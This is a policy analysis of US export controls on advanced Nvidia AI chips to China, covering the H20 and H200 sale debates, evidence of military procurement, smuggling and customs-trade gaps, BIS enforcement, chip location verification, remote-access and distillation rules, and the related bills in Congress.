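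Supporters of sales can reasonably argue that Beijing would have no reason to block Nvidia if Nvidia's chips didn't hurt Huawei. This counts against Sobolik's flat dismissal of the claim that sales would make China dependent on American chips. But sales can create dependence only if China buys, and Beijing anticipated this strategy. By admitting some chips case by case, it can relieve the worst shortages at ByteDance and Tencent and still leave most of the market to Huawei. Since manufacturing limits Huawei's output, an Nvidia chip sold in 2026 probably did more to increase China's compute than to reduce Huawei's sales.

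The same refusals also make Sobolik's warnings look too strong, because chips that China refuses don't help Chinese AI. In August 2025 he suggested that Beijing's complaints about the H20's security might be a bid for more advanced chips. Trump offered a better chip four months later, but China refused most of those too. China seems to have truly wanted independence, even if it was also bargaining.

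Huang's two claims about the H20 are also hard to reconcile. An obsolete chip wouldn't keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei, and one good enough to keep them would help them build better AI. The sellers could avoid this problem by offering a chip that is better than Huawei's but worse than what Americans use. The H200 roughly fits that description, so it is a more serious test of their argument than the H20 was.

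### What a ban costs American companies

The commercial argument against tight controls rests on how companies fund chip design, not on a theory about Chinese intentions. Chip design is expensive, and companies pay for the next generation out of sales of the current one. ITIF agreed that advanced chips should stay out of Chinese military systems, but thought that banning the H20 went too far and would create openings for Chinese competitors. Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst, made a similar case in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2026, arguing that tighter limits would make American companies less competitive worldwide and could lose the United States the AI race.

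Sobolik replied in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* that the controls "don't seem to be materially harming Nvidia", and quoted Huang's boast from February that "computing demand is growing exponentially". A chief executive's sales talk is weak evidence, but events in November supported it. When Nvidia gave up its H200 sales to China, Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, said demand for newer chips would keep overall revenue from suffering.

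Shortages also strengthen Sobolik's case. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, and analysts quoted in CSIS's *Export Controls* worried that making H200s for China would use up capacity that could serve American customers. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a ban on one buyer mostly changes who gets the chips. Nvidia did lose $5.5 billion on the H20, because it had built stock and placed orders for a product meant only for China. That loss is a good argument for giving companies notice of new rules, but a weaker one for allowing the sales indefinitely.

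None of this fully answers Chilson, who is concerned about competitiveness over many years. Strong demand in 2026 doesn't mean that Nvidia would win back Chinese customers after they had spent a decade buying from Huawei, or that the boom will last. Sobolik's reply also covers only direct sales, which would bring in under $10 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that November's new rules on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Nvidia would therefore lose much less revenue by giving up H200 sales to China than if China were cut off from American compute everywhere.

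### Whether the PLA would use the chips

Huang told CNN in 2025 that "we don't have to worry about" China's military using American chips, and that the PLA did not need them to build its forces. His argument has some merit, because an army that relied on Nvidia would depend on its main rival for supplies and have good reason to fear hidden weaknesses in the hardware.

In a July 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Sobolik and a group of former Trump officials and security specialists disputed Huang's claim. They described the H20's main buyers as nominally civilian but wrote that they "fully expect" the PLA to use both the chips and the AI models they support. Days later, as Sobolik recounts in The Dispatch, news broke that the PLA had made several procurement requests for the H20 and other Nvidia hardware over the previous year.

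A procurement request proves that someone in the PLA wanted the chips, but not that a supplier delivered them, let alone that the military used them. If Huang meant that the PLA had no interest in Nvidia, the request contradicts him.

Sobolik also cites CSET's 2021 study of 343 PLA contracts involving AI, for uses such as armed drones, intelligence gathering and information operations. A contract is firmer evidence than a request because the buyer has committed to a purchase. These contracts establish that the PLA was buying AI before the American controls began, but their number does not show whose chips the systems ran on, and they came years before the H20 existed.

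By late 2026 there was evidence of actual purchases. A blacklisted Chinese university with deep PLA ties bought H200s in October, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported continuing acquisitions at a blacklisted computing centre. In November a congressional commission concluded that China's military was seeking Nvidia's best chips and that export controls were keeping it behind, according to Stan's *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (2026). These reports make Huang's reassurance hard to maintain, but they don't show an American chip being used in a Chinese weapon or command system.

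It is also unclear how much legal sales matter to China's military. If a blacklisted university can buy H200s, a military laboratory that needs a few dozen chips can probably get them whatever Washington decides. Legal sales make more difference to the total number of chips China can get. Tencent, one of the first companies to receive licensed H200s, is on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese Military Companies", and IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* says it is nearly impossible to verify who uses a chip once it is in China. The strongest point in the letter to Lutnick was that models matter as well as chips. If hundreds of thousands of H200s help civilian laboratories build better models, the PLA can adopt those models without buying Nvidia hardware.

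One of Sobolik's military examples is a weak reason to refuse China the H20, the chip he was writing about. He notes that the Pentagon used supercomputers to develop the GBU-57 "bunker buster" bomb, and warns against giving the PLA similar computing power. Simulations of that kind usually need 64-bit numbers for precision. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H20 performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, while the H200 performs 34 trillion, not counting its specialized matrix circuits. The example is therefore a much stronger reason to refuse the H200, which Trump approved in December 2025.

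### "No fact-based national security arguments"

Sobolik wrote in The Dispatch that there are "no fact-based national security arguments" for selling AI chips to China. That is too strong. Beijing has tried to keep Nvidia out, which suggests that sales would take some business from Huawei. Lutnick said the United States resumed chip sales to get Chinese rare earths flowing again, which is also a security argument because American weapons need those materials.

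Sobolik could reply that the extra compute China would gain outweighs both arguments. On the evidence since 2025 he would have a good case, because dependence has not developed and trading chips for rare earths invites Beijing to cut off the supply again. But this reply requires weighing benefits against harms, and in his sentence he denies that there is anything to weigh. He is more accurate in his letter answering Chilson, where he objects to the "faulty premise that no meaningful trade-offs exist" between security and trade with adversaries.

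### Two bills to take the decision away from the president

The January rule leaves the administration free to approve or refuse almost any sale. The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875 in the House, S. 4456 in the Senate) would limit that freedom by treating exports of advanced AI chips like arms sales. The administration would have to tell Congress before licensing a sale, and Congress would have 30 days to block it.

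The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026. At that point it included a two-year ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. In July Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill, the NDAA. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the final NDAA. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By then the ban had shrunk to at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the NDAA.

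Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Chilson objects that the act would help China by weakening American companies. Chatham House's doubts about chips as a chokepoint also apply to such bills. The review might also achieve little, since in arms sales the president can veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way. The Blackwell ban has more force, but it doesn't cover the H200, the chip Washington had agreed to sell.

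The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to customers in the United States before selling them to China. Congress dropped it from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against it. BIS then used the same idea in the January rule's certification that exports won't delay American orders. Giving American customers priority comes close to a ban when chips are scarce, but it hardly restricts sales when they are plentiful, even if the Pentagon is worried about the Chinese buyer. In a written statement in December 2026, Huang accepted the principle, saying that America should always get the most advanced chips first.

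Sobolik supported the AI OVERWATCH Act in his reply to Chilson. He does not appear to have endorsed the GAIN AI Act, which fits his reasoning less well because it would let China buy any chips Americans don't want.

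## Smuggling, remote access and weak enforcement

China has obtained far more American computing power without licences than with them. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, and ending Nvidia's legal sales would not remove them.

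Sobolik's July 2025 memo named two ways around the ban. Front companies buy chips in their own name for a hidden Chinese customer, and in transshipment, the goods pass through a permitted country on their way to China. The letter he signed in June 2026 adds remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over the internet, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

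### Front companies and transshipment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Grunewald points out that the servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Asking OBON where it would install them should therefore have raised suspicion.

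He finds that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than its business could use. In one case, Chinese financing filings show the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, whose own supplier was part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the filings.

The most contested case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but two of the eight data-centre operators it claimed to have visited said they had no Megaspeed servers.

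Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Huang told Congress that the company did not divert chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). The Commerce Department still put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

### How many chips have reached China

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. According to the technology analyst Patience, he acknowledged for the first time at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China. The remaining dispute is about how much smuggling takes place.

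Grunewald reports that two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips. It is unclear how many of these chips were Megaspeed's. Alice Huang is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, give a much larger total. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips in China together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be equivalent to about a million H100s. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind it.

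But some of the evidence is public. China's customs service records where imports were made, while Taiwan's customs service records where exports are shipped. A Taiwanese server shipped to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's statistics as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan to China as Taiwan does.

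The gap alone is weak evidence, because it includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence. In 2026 the average server in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade cost $350,000–450,000, about the price of a server with eight top AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more that year. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is roughly 220,000 chips, though a few of them could be licensed H200s.

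The total is therefore probably in the hundreds of thousands and could be about a million. If the higher figure is right, smuggling has added roughly as much compute as Chinese companies owned legally at the end of 2025. That supports Sobolik's complaint about enforcement, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same memo that the controls were "largely successful".

### Penalties and the agency that imposes them

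Sobolik blames Washington for the leaks. He wrote in the memo that multiple administrations had failed to enforce the controls, and that law firms "routinely advise their clients to violate these laws". In public notes on the 2026 rules, however, law firms tell clients to review their compliance. Lawyers may speak differently in private, but accusing them of routinely advising clients to break the law is serious and needs a good deal of evidence.

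Sobolik calls for steeper penalties, including financial sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This 1977 law lets the president freeze assets and forbid transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Entity List only restricts a company's access to American goods and technology. Financial sanctions could also stop American banks from dealing with the company, which would make it hard to borrow or pay in dollars. That could badly hurt a middleman buying billions of dollars' worth of servers, since such purchases usually take credit; Megaspeed, for example, reportedly borrowed from Alibaba.

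Sobolik's proposal depends on how well BIS can find offenders, because penalties do little to deter people who don't expect to be caught. If officials catch one shipment in ten and fine the smuggler twice its value, the expected fine is a fifth of the shipment's value, which the smuggler can add to the price. The memo does not discuss the agency's budget or staff.

BIS is small for the job. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million, which implies a budget of a little under $200 million. The servers that OBON reportedly received cost more than ten times that amount. BIS's funded positions grew from 403 to 585, but much of the recent money went to enforcing controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications technology.

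A 2024 Senate inquiry judged BIS's enforcement mostly inadequate and found that the agency had to rely on companies to comply voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department’s efforts to enact bans and sanction “inadequate”*. Enforcement may have worsened since then. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) described a 500-person agency that had lost a series of longtime officials and was issuing new regulations more slowly.

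Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked Congress for more enforcement money for fiscal 2027. He argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, Mollenkamp reported in *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. The sanctions Sobolik proposes would be much more effective with those agents.

### Checking where a chip is

Sobolik's other remedy for smuggling is to verify the chips' location. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 in the House, S. 1705 in the Senate) would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government about possible diversion, and the Commerce Department would have to study further safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced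 it in the House days later.

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

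A quick response proves that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be congested. A chip that doesn't respond may be switched off. Location verification could have confirmed within minutes which of Megaspeed's installed chips were in Southeast Asia, but it could not have distinguished chips in a warehouse from chips that somebody had disconnected and taken to China. Inspectors would still have had to visit, but they would have known which chips to look for.

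Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company was already tracking the location of its own AI chips in 2025.

Nvidia's main objection is about security. It wants "no backdoors", "no kill switches" and "no spyware" in its chips, because a feature that gives outsiders some control over a chip could also let in hackers. Customers abroad might distrust such a feature even if it were harmless. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the text it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence, which doesn't forbid a company from adding one. The quotation does still answer the charge that Congress would force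 Nvidia to build them.

Evasion is the harder problem. A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key could answer location checks from a computer in Singapore while the chip runs in China. Relaying the chip's own answers wouldn't make it seem nearer, because relaying adds delay. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which needs more research, but argues that a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Senator Tom Cotton's office also admits in a March 2026 letter that no tool is foolproof. The bill would therefore be more effective against smuggling on the scale of the OBON case than against a military laboratory that wants a few dozen chips.

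The costs should be modest if the check uses security features the chips already have, as the Foundation proposes, although 180 days is a short time to set up such a system worldwide. Nvidia has also weakened its own case because, according to Patience, it now makes some foreign cloud companies run its tracking program, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers over 100,000 GPUs.

### Remote access was mostly legal

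Better tracking doesn't prevent Chinese customers from remotely using chips that stay in their licensed location. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that cloud computing falls outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed could therefore install Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rent them to Alibaba. According to Grunewald, this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

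There was no rule to enforce here, so poor enforcement was not the cause. Sobolik and his co-signatories recognize this gap in the June 2026 letter, published by FDD Action, which calls controls on physical exports "necessary but insufficient". They want to bar Chinese-affiliated companies from advanced American compute in the cloud, make providers check who their customers are, and give the government clear power to enforce both.

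They back the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683 and S. 3519), which would extend export-control authority to the use of a chip over a network. The House has passed it, according to Patel and colleagues.

One reasonable argument for leaving remote access open is that a cloud company can cut off a customer in an emergency, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip from Shenzhen. Renting also earns money for American suppliers and may reduce demand for Huawei's chips. But a Chinese company that has downloaded the weights of a model it trained on rented chips keeps the model even after the cloud company cuts off its access.

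One practical objection to the bill is cost, since every cloud provider would have to check who owns its customers. Another is evasion, since a Chinese developer could rent chips through a company registered elsewhere. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for months, and the checks would at least make it harder to rent that many for that long under a false name.

### The rules of May and November 2026

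BIS tightened the rules twice in 2026. On May 31 it confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that this restated a requirement from November 2023. This is almost certainly the decision that the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in June.

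The AI diffusion rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS took a year to clear up the confusion, which is good evidence for Sobolik's charge that enforcement is haphazard.

The November rule was much more ambitious. It took effect on November 19, although some press reports called it a proposal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 760 of them reach it.

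The rule counts linked data centres as one, which makes it harder to split a large training job among several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". But the rule works by restricting exports, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

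Exporters also need licences to ship the chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, with an exception for American companies' own facilities. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries.

In his memo, Sobolik warned that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which was planning a huge data centre with American help, could give China access to the chips inside it. He wrote that the UAE had approved a Chinese military facility at Khalifa port in 2021, and that Emirati companies were interested in a Chinese police robot. He expected countries like the UAE to want both American compute and Chinese robots, and doubted that US officials could keep the two apart.

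The two examples show that the Emirates have close ties to both powers, but neither involves a diverted chip. Those ties are a good reason to inspect the data centres but a weak reason to refuse the chips. Sales to the Emirates already needed a licence, while the biggest suspected diversions were in Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed and OBON could buy chips more freely.

### The Huang scandal and the November rule

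The press linked the November rule to a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom the US government suspects of spying for China, and Nvidia opened an investigation on November 8. He resigned four days later, and BIS released the rule on November 16. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called it the latest sign that the "Jensen Huang saga" was influencing the administration. Nvidia reinstated him later that month. He told Congress that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information.

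The scandal may well explain the rule's timing but is less likely to explain its content. Officials could hardly have drafted 132 pages of regulation in four days, and both the *Journal* and Wiley described the rule as long-awaited. Oddly, BIS (2026) did not take credit for the rule, announcing that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

It had an immediate effect. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. Some of those projects presumably had no Chinese customers, so this was the kind of harm that critics of the diffusion rule had predicted.

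### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the developer some of the benefit of the compute used to build the stronger model without owning the chips. Chip controls can't stop distillation, because only text crosses the border, but they do limit it, because the developer still needs chips to train and run its own model.

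The letter calls large-scale distillation of American models "theft" and supports H.R. 8283, which would punish it with sanctions and other penalties to make such attacks "cost more than they yield".

American companies would have to identify the culprit before Washington could punish anyone, which will be difficult because a developer can spread its questions over many accounts and intermediaries so that each looks like an ordinary customer. Stricter identity checks would help but would also burden legitimate users. The law would also need a clear line between an attack and normal use, because developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Sanctions seem most likely to deter large Chinese companies with business abroad, since a small laboratory with no foreign assets has little to lose.

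### The June 2026 letter

In the June 17 letter, Sobolik and 21 others asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to put five measures into the NDAA for fiscal 2027: the three bills on chip location, remote access and distillation, the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip sales, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. They argued that America's lead in chips is "real but fragile", and that China could erase it through any gap that Congress left open.

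The signatories included more than the usual China hawks. Five worked for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies or its advocacy arm and three for Hudson, but the heads of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign on the risks of AI itself, also signed. No signatory represented a chipmaker or a cloud company, which would bear most of the cost. David Feith and Chris McGuire, two of the experts whose testimony and estimates support Sobolik's case, signed too, so they are allies in this campaign as well as analysts.

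By early December, none of the five measures had become law. The one on chip sales was closest, because the last holdout had agreed to attach a shortened version to the final NDAA. The House had passed the remote access bill on its own, and its Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act.

The November rule already meets much of the letter's request on remote access. But BIS dropped the diffusion rule with a single announcement, and it could drop this one the same way unless Congress writes the restriction into law.
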